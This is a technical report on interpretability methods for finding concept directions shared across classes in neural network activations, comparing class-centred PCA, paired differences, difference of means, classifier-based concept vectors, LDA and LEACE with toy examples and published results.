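# Recovering Shared Concept Directions in Neural Network Feature Spaces

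## What is a concept direction, and what does it mean for classes to share one?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers along which a concept, such as night-time in a photograph, becomes more present. Classes of input share a concept direction when the same direction works for all of them. For example, pictures of cats, dogs and cars share a night-time direction if a single direction represents night-time in all three, but not if each class has its own, even though the concept has the same name in each.

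A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The numbers a layer produces for an input are that input's activation at that layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats a layer with m neurons as a function that turns an input into a vector of m numbers. This vector is a point in an m-dimensional space, which is the layer's feature space. We can't picture a space with 4,096 dimensions, the width of the language model Llama 2 7B, but lengths, angles and averages work the same way there as in two dimensions.

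Similar inputs tend to produce activations that are near each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which tend to score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other features, so their activations form a cluster. A class here means any group into which someone sorts the inputs, such as an image category, a topic or a language, and its centroid is the mean of its inputs' activations.

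### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions first drew wide attention with word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors learned by a small language model. The offset (vector difference) from "apples" to "apple" was nearly the same as the offset from "cars" to "car", and the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". The researchers wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" To answer one, they added the offset between the first two words to the third word's vector, then chose the word whose vector had the smallest angle to the result. Their best vectors got 39.6% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of 1%.

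So a single offset worked for many nouns, or many verbs, which already makes it a shared direction. But such offsets did not work reliably. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported score of 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

Kim and colleagues brought a similar idea to image classifiers with the concept activation vector (CAV), the direction a linear classifier finds when it separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The user picks the examples, so the concept need not have been labeled in the network's training data. They also warned that a random set of images yields a vector too, a problem that applies to every method of this kind.

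The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase, and count 447 new papers using it in 2025, up from two in 2022.

People mean different things by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three readings:

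- Subspace: the differences queen minus king, woman minus man and so on all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation, can read the concept off.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They prove that the three fit together under a suitable choice of geometry, though only for the last layer of a language model. Elsewhere they might not, since a probe can read a concept from a layer even if the network's later computation doesn't use it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, so evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support another.

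The strong version of the claim, that networks represent every feature by a direction, has clear counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take two dimensions. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists a small recurrent network that stores positions in a sequence in concentric shells, and two language models in which researchers found a linear map from country to capital but none from company to chief executive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the weaker claim that treating features as directions is a useful approximation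 in some settings.

The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but hardly any evidence could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs in every claim. Their best example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it was "mine" or "yours". A small change in the definition of the concept determined whether a direction existed, so any claim that classes share a direction needs to be just as specific.

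### Cosine similarity, and why most directions are nearly perpendicular

To compare two directions u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The value doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

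What counts as a high cosine depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If two unit vectors are chosen at random in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along axis 1. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. By symmetry, that coordinate averages 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.3 could easily arise by chance, but in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016, which puts 0.3 about 19 standard deviations from the mean.

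This means a layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store and still make linearly readable can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But it also means that a cosine near zero is easy to get. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to work that reads meaning into perpendicular concept vectors, because the same perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including places where it should not.

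The 1/√d rule also assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, which raises chance cosines. It is safer to compute the baseline from the data, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) does by comparing its cosines with those from random pairs of real images.

A deeper worry about cosines is that they depend on the choice of dot product, and nothing in training singles out the ordinary one as right. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and shear a language model's output word vectors and apply the compensating change to its final-layer activations without changing any output probability, but the cosines do change. Using the ordinary dot product here, as in most of the literature, is therefore a convention.

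### An additive model and a toy example

A simple model makes "sharing" precise. For an input from class c, write its activation h as

h = m(c) + a·v + e

where m(c) is the centroid of the class, v is the concept direction (a vector of length 1), a is the amount of the concept in this input, and e is noise, meaning everything else that makes one cat picture differ from another. Since m(c) is the class average, a measures the concept relative to that average: positive for more night than usual in the class, negative for less.

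*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses a closely related model. It describes an image patch as a constant, plus concept directions weighted by their amounts, plus "distractor" directions that carry unrelated information. It also separates a concept's encoding direction, which is how the concept is added to the activation, from its decoding direction, which is best for measuring the concept's amount. The two differ whenever a distractor overlaps with the concept, because a good decoding direction tilts away from the distractor. In the model above, v is the encoding direction.

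The amount a can vary, so night may shift the activations for cars further than those for cats, but the direction must be the same. Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish this definition from a stronger one, which requires the same displacement every time. The model is wrong for any concept that moves the activations along a curve.

In the toy example, three classes of equal size (cats, dogs and cars) have centroids at −6, 0 and 6 on axis 1 and at zero on every other axis. Half the pictures in each class show night, which puts their mean activation at +2 on axis 2, and the other half show day, which puts it at −2. Every axis also has independent noise with variance 1. Night-time cat pictures therefore average (−6, 2, 0, …, 0), and daytime car pictures average (6, −2, 0, …, 0). In each class, the mean of the night pictures minus the mean of the day pictures is 4 units along axis 2, so v points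 along axis 2 for all three classes.

### Shared, overlapping and unrelated directions

To allow for disagreement, give each class its own direction v(c) in place of v. Three cases follow.

The direction is shared if all the v(c) are the same, within a stated tolerance. The toy example is built this way.

The directions overlap if they differ by class but share a component. Suppose each class's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with a common axis s, and the remaining components are perpendicular to one another. The directions of any two classes then have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so comparing classes in pairs understates how well s would approximate each class's direction.

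The directions are unrelated if the cosines between them are no higher than chance, though each class may still have a good night-time direction of its own.

Whether two classes share a direction affects how well one class's direction works on the other. Suppose we use the night-time direction for cats to classify car pictures. We subtract the car centroid from each picture's features and label the picture "night" if the result has a positive component along the cat direction. If the noise is normally distributed, this gets 97.7% of cars right when the direction is shared. When the cat and car directions have a cosine of 0.64, it gets 90% right, whereas the common axis s would get 94.5%. When they are unrelated, it gets 50%, which is chance. When they are opposite (a cosine of −1), it gets 97.7% wrong. Park and colleagues include the sign in their definition for this reason, and this report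 also does not count opposite directions as shared.

Sonthalia and colleagues make a similar distinction for image models. Their classes are "regimes", visually distinct groups such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. They ask whether a change such as two to three has no consistent direction, a separate direction in each regime, or one direction shared by all regimes. Across 46 models and ten families of concepts, they detected a direction within a regime in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one regime fitted another better than chance in only 52.2%. Finding a direction within every class is therefore little evidence that the classes share one, so sharing is a separate question.

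Some concepts need more than one direction. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept subspace as all linear combinations of a few basis vectors. In the additive model, a·v becomes a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ and so on, with a separate amount for each basis vector. The circle of weekdays is an example, and Engels and colleagues are willing to call it linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Classes can share a subspace even if their directions within it differ. Two classes can always share a plane, because any two lines through the origin lie in a common one, so a shared plane would be a real finding only with more classes, such as ten.

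A concept's subspace may also not be unique, so calling it "the" subspace can be misleading. Naowarat and colleagues used two standard methods to find subspaces for gender and for profession in the language model BERT. Both methods found subspaces that contained all the readable information about the concept. With one method, a good deal of that information was also present outside the subspace, while with the other, almost none was.

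### Why anyone wants shared directions

A shared direction is useful mostly because it reduces the need for labels. Suppose someone has marked which cat pictures show night, but not which car pictures do. If the direction is shared, the cat labels are enough to build a probe that detects night in cars, an edit that adds or removes it, or a monitor that tracks it while the model runs. The probe still needs a reference point from the new class, since a car's position along v includes the car centroid. In the model, unlabelled pictures of cars are enough to estimate that point, as long as night and day are about equally common among them. Sonthalia and colleagues tried such a transfer, using a midpoint computed from five images for each value of the concept in the new regime. Across models, accuracy rose with the agreement between regimes.

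Finding the same direction in many classes also helps show that it represents the concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that the step from "king" to "queen" is a step from male to female, but also from words starting with k to words starting with q, and from one playing card to another. A direction that recurs in many classes is less likely to reflect such incidental differences than one found in a single class, unless all the classes share the same incidental difference.

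### Variance, covariance and principal components

The remaining tools describe how activations spread. The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. For activations h with mean m, the variance along a unit vector u is the average of (u · (h − m))². The covariance matrix C gives this variance for any u as uᵀCu. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations from the mean on axes i and j, so the diagonal entries are the variances along each axis, and the other entries measure how activations on two axes vary together.

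Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the unit vector along which the variance is largest, then for the one with the largest variance among all those perpendicular to it, and so on. To maximise uᵀCu while keeping the length of u at 1, one sets the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero, which gives

Cu = λu

This is an eigenvector problem, because C scales u by λ without turning it. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that λ is the variance along u, so the principal components are the eigenvectors of C in decreasing order of eigenvalue. PCA uses no labels, and −u also solves the equation, so someone has to look at examples to learn which end of the direction is night. PCA also depends on the choice of dot product, as Yao and colleagues point out, while a plain difference of means does not.

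When the activations come in classes, their covariance splits in two. The deviation of an activation from the overall mean is its deviation from its own centroid plus the centroid's deviation from the overall mean. Multiply out and average, and the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a centroid average to zero within its class. What remains is

T = B + W

where T is the total covariance, B the between-class covariance (the spread of the centroids, each weighted by the size of its class) and W the within-class covariance (the average spread around the centroids).

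In the toy example every off-diagonal entry is zero, so the variances along the axes fully describe the covariance. The centroids contribute (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24 on axis 1, night and day contribute 4 on axis 2, and noise adds 1 on every axis.

| | Between-class (B) | Within-class (W) | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 (which class) | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Axis 2 (night or day) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Every other axis | 0 | 1 | 1 |

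The night-time direction has the largest variance in W but only the second largest in T, so the first direction PCA returns depends on which matrix it is applied to.

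## How does principal component analysis recover a shared direction?

PCA finds a shared concept direction only if the concept is the largest source of variance in its input vectors. That depends heavily on which vectors go in. With activations from several classes, one can use the activations as they are, subtract each class's centroid first, keep only the centroids, or take differences between matched examples with and without the concept. For the toy example of cats, dogs and cars, the variances come out as follows:

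| Input to PCA | Axis 1 (which class) | Axis 2 (night or day) | Every other axis | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations | 25 | 5 | 1 | Class |
| Class-centred activations | 1 | 5 | 1 | Night-time |
| Centroids | 24 | 0 | 0 | Class |
| Paired differences, centred | 2 | 2 | 2 | Noise |
| Paired differences, uncentred or with random signs | 2 | 18 | 2 | Night-time |

### Activations and centroids

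If we pool all the pictures and subtract one overall mean, PCA works on the total covariance T, whose first component separates the classes and whose second captures night-time. With class centroids at −a, 0 and a, the variance on axis 1 is 2a²/3 + 1, so night-time would come first if a were below about 2.4. But real datasets often have many classes, and the centroids of C classes can spread over C − 1 dimensions, so the concept may come after many components that only identify the class.

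Subtracting the overall mean can also change which direction PCA returns. For any set of vectors h with mean m, the average of hhᵀ equals the covariance plus mmᵀ, so PCA without centring treats a large mean like a large variance. If every activation in the toy example also had a constant 10 on axis 3, uncentred PCA would return axis 3 first, with a score of 101, even though only noise varies along it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) observes that in practice the first uncentred component is almost collinear with the mean.

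Class-centring leaves only the within-class covariance W, so PCA now returns the concept. This takes class labels but no concept labels.

Differences between random pictures of the same class would give the same answer, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the covariance of one draw. The variance is then 10 on axis 2 and 2 on every other axis. If the random pairs mix classes, the differences have twice the total covariance instead, and axis 1 again has the largest variance, 50 compared with 10 on axis 2.

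Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used random pairs in this way to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness in language models. They took between 5 and 128 pairs of texts, scaled each difference to length 1 and kept the first principal component. They report that random pairing often worked well. This is a little surprising, because apart from the scaling, the method amounts to PCA on the plain covariance. The wording of the prompts probably helped. They used a template to ask the model to consider the amount of the concept in each text, which should make the concept a major source of variance.

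PCA on the centroids alone misses night-time because half the pictures in every class show night, so the centroids do not differ along axis 2. If night were more common among cars than among cats, the centroids would also differ along that axis, but PCA would return a direction that mixes night-time with class. Centroid PCA suits concepts that vary between classes, and researchers have used it on the roles that a language model can play.

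### Paired differences, and how centring can delete the concept

If we take pairs of pictures from the same class, one at night and one by day, and subtract the day activation from the night activation, the centroid cancels. The difference averages 4 on axis 2, and the noise of the two pictures adds up to a variance of 2 on every axis.

The concept is now in the mean of the differences, which standard PCA subtracts first. Every axis then has variance 2, so the first component is whichever direction happens to have the most noise in the sample. Without centring, the mean square is 4² + 2 = 18 on axis 2 and 2 on the others. Multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random brings the mean to about zero without changing any squares, so the variance on axis 2 is about 18 even if the software centres the data.

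Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, built a case against PCA on this problem. They consider an ideal dataset in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*. The mean of the differences is exactly v*. The first principal component is undefined, since identical vectors have no variance. They also prove that, of all vectors v, the mean difference minimises the average of

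|h₊ − h₋ − v|²

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations in a pair. The proof needs only the fact that the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them. So the theorem favours the mean difference for steering only to the extent that squared distance between activations is the right thing to minimise, and nobody has shown that a model's behaviour follows it.

The argument about undefined components applies only to centred differences. If we flip the signs of half the differences in the ideal dataset, half equal v* and the other half equal −v*. All the variance then lies along v*, and PCA recovers it exactly, up to sign.

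Published recipes vary. Zou and colleagues give the differences alternating signs when they study "functions" such as honesty, where they know which member of each pair is which. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes PCA with random signs. The steering toolkit EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has two versions. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves half the difference and its negative. These always average zero, so centring does not remove the concept (4.5 against 0.5 in the toy example). The other applies PCA directly to the differences, so the result depends on whether the PCA routine centres them.

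PCA on centred differences can still recover the concept direction if the strength of the concept differs between classes. For example, if night shifts cats by 2 units, dogs by 4 and cars by 6, this variation adds 8/3 to the variance along axis 2. PCA then picks out that axis because its variance is 4.67, while the next largest is 2. If the shift were the same for every class, centring would remove it and PCA would fail.

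Im and Li also compared the methods by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking, and scoring it on questions with two possible answers. Average accuracy across the behaviours was 75% with the mean difference, 57% with a classifier's direction, and 53% with PCA on either the differences or the raw activations.

I would not read the whole gap as a failure of direction.

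Length may explain part of the gap between the PCA and mean-difference vectors, because the PCA vectors had length 1 and the researchers multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. But length can't explain why, when the researchers plotted the activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative examples did not separate along the PCA direction.

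The answer letters may be the cause, because the two members of each pair end in different letters. Every difference therefore includes the change of letter, and if the desired answer is A in half the questions and B in the rest, the sign of that change varies from question to question. In the toy example, a letter effect of ±5 on axis 3 would give that axis a variance of 25 + 2 = 27, more than the 18 for the concept, so PCA would return the letter direction even with random signs. In the mean difference, the letter effects cancel and the 4 units on axis 2 remain. Random signs solve the centring problem, but the concept must still produce more variance than anything else that differs within the pairs.

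### The procedure step by step

Without concept labels, class-centred PCA is the natural choice. The full procedure has six steps.

1. **Balance the classes.** Draw the same number of inputs, n, from each of the C classes. Otherwise the largest class dominates W, and the first component may describe that class alone.
2. **Centre.** Subtract from each activation the centroid of its own class.
3. **Decompose.** Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components. The squared entries on the diagonal of S, divided by the number of rows, are their variances.
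4. **Choose how many components to keep.** A common rule keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. This can keep a great deal of noise. In a 100-dimensional version of the toy example, the within-class variances add up to 104, and reaching 95% of that takes 95 components, 94 of which are noise. The sharp drop from 5 to 1 after the first component is a better guide here, though sampling error can blur such a drop.
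5. **Fix the sign.** Use a few labelled examples to decide which end of the component is night.
6. **Name the component.** Sort the inputs by their position along it, compare the two extremes, propose a concept, and check the proposal on new examples.

To choose the vector's sign, Xu and colleagues average the projections of the positive examples and of the negative examples, and flip the vector if the positive average is lower. Zou and colleagues also use labels to choose the sign, even where they found the direction without labels. If there are several classes, it is worth applying the rule to each one separately. If night-time is at the positive end for cats and at the negative end for cars, the two classes have opposite directions, and PCA does not reveal this because a direction and its opposite have the same variance.

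Each component should also be named by looking at the most extreme pictures within each class, since the most extreme pictures overall might all be cats. If two components have equal variance, any rotation of them within their plane fits the data equally well, so only the plane should be named. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, prove a similar result for a linear model of tasks, where the data can determine the concept subspace but not a particular set of axes within it.

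### Is the component shared, or does one class produce it?

Class-centring does not guarantee that a component is shared. Suppose cats also vary in fur colour, which adds a variance of 15 on axis 3 for cats and nothing for dogs or cars. Averaged over the three classes, axis 3 has variance 1 + 15/3 = 6, so it becomes the first component, ahead of the night-time direction on axis 2, which has variance 5. The variances within each class show that axis 3 is not shared, since its variance is 16 for cats but only 1 for dogs and cars, while axis 2 has variance 5 in all three classes.

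Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, turned this check into a method for language models, which they presented in July 2026. Their classes are tasks, such as arithmetic, commonsense questions and physical reasoning. They ran 128 prompts per task and recorded the activations while the model generated its answers. They then balanced the tasks, subtracted each task's mean, pooled the results and applied PCA, keeping the k components that explain 95% of the variance. For task t and component i they computed

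r(t, i) = (variance of task t along component i) / (variance of task t along all k components)

and called a component shared if r reached a threshold in enough tasks. Their default threshold was 0.001. In Llama 2 7B Chat, where k was 2,989 at layer 10, that is about three times the share each component would have if the variance were spread evenly.

By this rule, 109 of the 2,989 components were shared. Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had between 73 and 124 shared components. When the researchers permuted the data within each task, or scrambled it with random rotations and repeated the PCA, almost no components passed. The paper is unclear about how strict the rule was, because it describes the required eight tasks as all the tasks in one place and as a majority of 13 in another.

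The count of 109 shared components means little by itself because it depends heavily on the threshold. The count was 2,353 at a threshold of 0.0001 and one at 0.01. With a threshold of 0.0003 and 13 tasks, two of the four models no longer had more shared components than the scrambled data.

Shao and colleagues then removed the shared components from the activations while Llama 2 generated answers. Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 21.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 47.4% to 27.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, both close to guessing. As a control, they removed 1,843 non-shared components with about the same total squared length, and accuracy was 54.0% and 46.5%. Accuracy on a task still fell when they left that task out while estimating the components, so the components were not merely fitted to the test tasks.

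The results also depended on when the activations were recorded. Removing 48 components estimated during answer generation lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, whereas removing 48 estimated while the model read the prompt changed it by only 0.2 points. A direction shared across tasks at one stage of processing may therefore be unimportant at another.

It is less clear what the shared components represent. Putting them back corrected every multiple-choice answer that removing them had made wrong, but this more or less undoes the edit. On a set of algebra questions, components copied from a different question worked about as well, so they can't have carried the answer to the particular question and may have been largely constant across questions. The researchers subtracted the task means before PCA but removed the components from uncentred activations, so they also removed part of the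 mean.

A separate analysis split a 32-dimensional shared subspace into 3 dimensions tied to the model's output and 29 others. Removing the 29 lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 27.3%, while removing the 3 did not lower it. Probes on the 29 dimensions could detect almost perfectly whether the current token was a digit, with an average precision of 0.97 out of 1. So the subspace contains recognisable information, but the results don't show that each component represents a single concept.

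More generally, judging components by variance can mislead because a component can vary in every class without being a concept direction in any of them. Suppose night-time has perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ in cats, dogs and cars respectively. All three have the same variance in the pooled covariance, 1 + 4/3 = 2.33, so PCA may return any mixture of them. One possible result is the equal blend (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/√3, which has a variance of 2.33 in every class and would pass the test as perfectly shared, even though its cosine with each class's own direction is only 0.58.

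### Common principal components and joint variation

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone looked for concepts in neural networks. In 1984 Bernhard Flury proposed the common principal components model, in which the covariance of class c is

W(c) = V Λ(c) Vᵀ

All classes share the same perpendicular axes, the columns of V, but each class has its own variances along them, which are the diagonal entries of Λ(c). Flury estimated V by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed data, and gave a test of whether the classes share the same axes.

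This model resolves the tie because v₁, v₂ and v₃ are principal components of all three classes, while the equal blend is not a principal component of any of them. The variances along v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 5, 1 and 1 for cats, 1, 5 and 1 for dogs, and 1, 1 and 5 for cars, so each direction has high variance in only one class. A "common" axis in Flury's sense is therefore not necessarily a shared concept direction, and one also has to check the class variances in Λ(c).

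Flury's model is too strict for directions that merely overlap, because it requires the class covariances to share a full set of axes. In the earlier example, where each class's direction had a cosine of 0.8 with a common axis s, the covariances have no such set in common. Ordinary class-centred PCA does quite well here. Its first component is the normalised average of the three directions, which has a cosine of 0.92 with s and 0.87 with each class's own direction. The variance along this component is 4.04, compared with 1.48 along each of the next two.

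Other methods explicitly split the data into joint and individual parts. The best known is JIVE (joint and individual variation explained), which Eric Lock and colleagues published in 2013. It treats each data matrix as the sum of a joint part, an individual part and noise. The joint and individual parts each have few dimensions and are perpendicular to each other. JIVE was developed for several kinds of measurement on the same samples, such as gene expression and microRNA levels in the same tumours. Classes of activations have different samples but the same coordinates, so the rows and columns swap roles. In the fur example, an ideal split would assign night-time to the joint part and fur colour to the individual part for cats. The user must choose how many dimensions each part has, and JIVE includes permutation tests for this.

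### Variance is not meaning

All these methods still rank directions by variance, and the concept someone is looking for may not vary the most. Class-centring removes the differences between class averages, which can be a large source of variance, but it leaves other variation within the classes. If pictures of all three classes also differ in zoom, which adds a variance of 9 along some axis, then class-centred PCA returns zoom first, with a variance of 10 compared with 5 for night-time. Zoom would also pass any test of whether a direction is shared, because it is shared, even though it isn't the night-time direction.

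Rare concepts are especially hard to recover with principal component analysis because they contribute little variance. If a fraction p of the pictures show night, and night shifts the activation by 4 units, the concept contributes 16p(1 − p) to the variance. This contribution is 4 when half the pictures show night but only 0.76 when 5% do, even though the shift is the same size.

PCA also forces its components to be perpendicular, but concept directions need not be. Suppose night-time and blur vary independently, with equal variance, along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The first component then lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to each, and the second is perpendicular to the first. Neither component matches the night-time or blur direction, and more data would not fix this.

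One remedy is to say which variation is uninteresting. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) uses a target dataset and a background dataset, and looks for directions with high variance in the target and low variance in the background. As *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) sets out, the solution is the first eigenvector of

C(target) − α·C

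where α controls how heavily background variance counts against a direction. At α = 0 this is ordinary PCA.

In the toy example, let the target be all the pictures and the background only the daytime ones. The background has the same variance as the target on every axis except axis 2, the night-time axis, where it has 1 instead of 5. With α = 1, axis 2 scores 4 and every other axis scores 0, including the axes for class and zoom. Any α above 0.83 ranks night-time above class. The method needs no class labels, but someone has to know that the background pictures were taken by day, which is already a label for the concept.

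## Do methods that use concept labels find the same direction?

Methods that use concept labels often find different directions. Given pictures labeled night or day, some methods estimate the encoding direction (how the activations change from day to night) and others the decoding direction (the best filter for telling night from day). The two agree only if the encoding direction is a principal component of the noise. Otherwise they can differ greatly, even when both separate the pictures almost perfectly.

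### The estimators and what they optimise

Suppose someone has labelled pictures of cats as night or day. Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the night pictures, μ₋ that of the day pictures, and d = μ₊ − μ₋. Let S be the average covariance of the activations around their own group's mean. S is like the within-class covariance W, but with pictures grouped by concept value instead of image class.

The difference of means is simply d. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive it from a regression that predicts the activation from the label. The regression minimises the average of

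|h − t·v − b|²

over the vectors v and b, where h is an activation and t its label (1 for night, 0 for day). The best v is the covariance of h with t divided by the variance of t, which works out to exactly d.

A classifier-based CAV comes from the opposite regression, which predicts the label from the activation. The ridge version minimises the average of

(t − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²

where b is now a single number and the weight vector w is the CAV. Its solution is proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. With no penalty that is S⁻¹d, and with a very large penalty it is almost d. So λ, which looks like a technical setting, turns the CAV from the decoding direction toward the encoding direction. Logistic regression instead maximises the probability of the correct labels, and the support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, looks for the widest margin between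 the two groups.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises

(w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

which is the squared gap between the groups along w, relative to the noise along w. The solution is again S⁻¹d. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no linear classifier can do better than one along this direction, and logistic regression arrives at it too, given enough data.

A concept with many values, such as profession with 28 values, usually needs a subspace rather than a single direction. Multinomial logistic regression has one weight vector per value, and these vectors span the subspace. LDA uses the leading eigenvectors of S⁻¹B, where B is now the covariance of the value means. Centroid PCA keeps the subspace that the value means span. The covariance method computes the covariance of the activation with an indicator for each value. For value k this is pₖ(μₖ − μ), where pₖ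 is the fraction of inputs with that value and μ is the overall mean, so the method gives the span of the centred value means. With two values, centroid PCA on centred means and the covariance method both give the line along d.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, uses both directions. For two values it replaces h by

h − d · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·d), with w = S⁻¹d

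It measures the concept with the decoding filter and subtracts it along the encoding direction. For a concept with many values, the subtracted part is P(h − μ), with P = M⁻¹UUᵀM. The whitening matrix M rescales the activations to have variance 1 in every direction, and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the covariance method's vectors after that rescaling. After the subtraction, the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept, so no linear classifier can do better on the fitting data than one that ignores the activations.

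### Correlated noise in two dimensions

Take the night-time shift of the earlier toy example, 4 units along one axis, and add a second axis that records how much sky a picture shows. Night has no effect on the second axis. The noise has variance 1 on each axis and a correlation of 0.8, so pictures with a lot of sky also tend to score high on the night axis. Then

d = (4, 0) and S⁻¹d ∝ (1, −0.8)

The filter subtracts 0.8 times the sky reading because a picture with a lot of sky probably has an inflated night reading. This lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises accuracy from 97.7% to 99.96%. Both directions classify well, but their cosine similarity is only 0.78.

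If the sky axis is shrunk by a factor of ten, the filter must weight it ten times as heavily, and the filter's cosine with d falls to 0.12. Neither accuracy changes, because the information is the same. Pahde and colleagues prove that in logistic regression without a penalty, multiplying an axis by some factor divides the weight on that axis by the same factor. The axis's entry in the difference of means is instead multiplied by that factor.

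They also give a formula for rotated noise. Suppose the concept lies along the first axis, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction plus one extra component of variance 1 along (sin α, cos α). The best filter is then proportional to

(1, −sin α cos α / (σ² + cos² α))

which equals the concept direction only if the extra noise is parallel or perpendicular to it.

The difference matters when editing activations. In the original example, adding d to the average day picture gives the average night picture. Adding the filter direction until the night reading rises by 4 also lowers the sky reading by 3.2. Among real night pictures with the same night reading, sky readings have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the edited activation is unlike any of them.

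The encoding direction can also be useless for reading. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with two long, parallel ellipses. A shift along their length may be part of moving one onto the other, but the ellipses overlap along that direction, and only a different direction separates them. They find it surprising that classification directions steer language models at all, and leave the reason as an open question.

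Comparing CAVs can also hide a shared direction. Suppose night moves cats and cars by the same d, but the correlation between the two axes is +0.8 for cats and −0.8 for cars. The best filters are then proportional to (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.22, so someone comparing the two CAVs would wrongly conclude that the classes hardly share a direction. The cat filter also gets only 88% of cars right, while the difference of means from cats gets 97.7%.

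### What the divergence does in image networks

Pahde and colleagues took the distinction from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that a classifier's weights mix the signal with any noise the classifier is cancelling. To measure the problem in image networks, Pahde's team used images whose concepts they controlled. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated cartoon birds of ten species, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape.

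For each image they could then compute the true shift, which is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true shift than the SVM's direction was at all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets, although the SVM separated the examples better. The comparison is biased towards the difference of means, because the true shift is an encoding direction, but it still shows that the two methods can find different directions in real networks. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, since most of the classifiers in the bird experiments were more than 90% accurate on unseen images.

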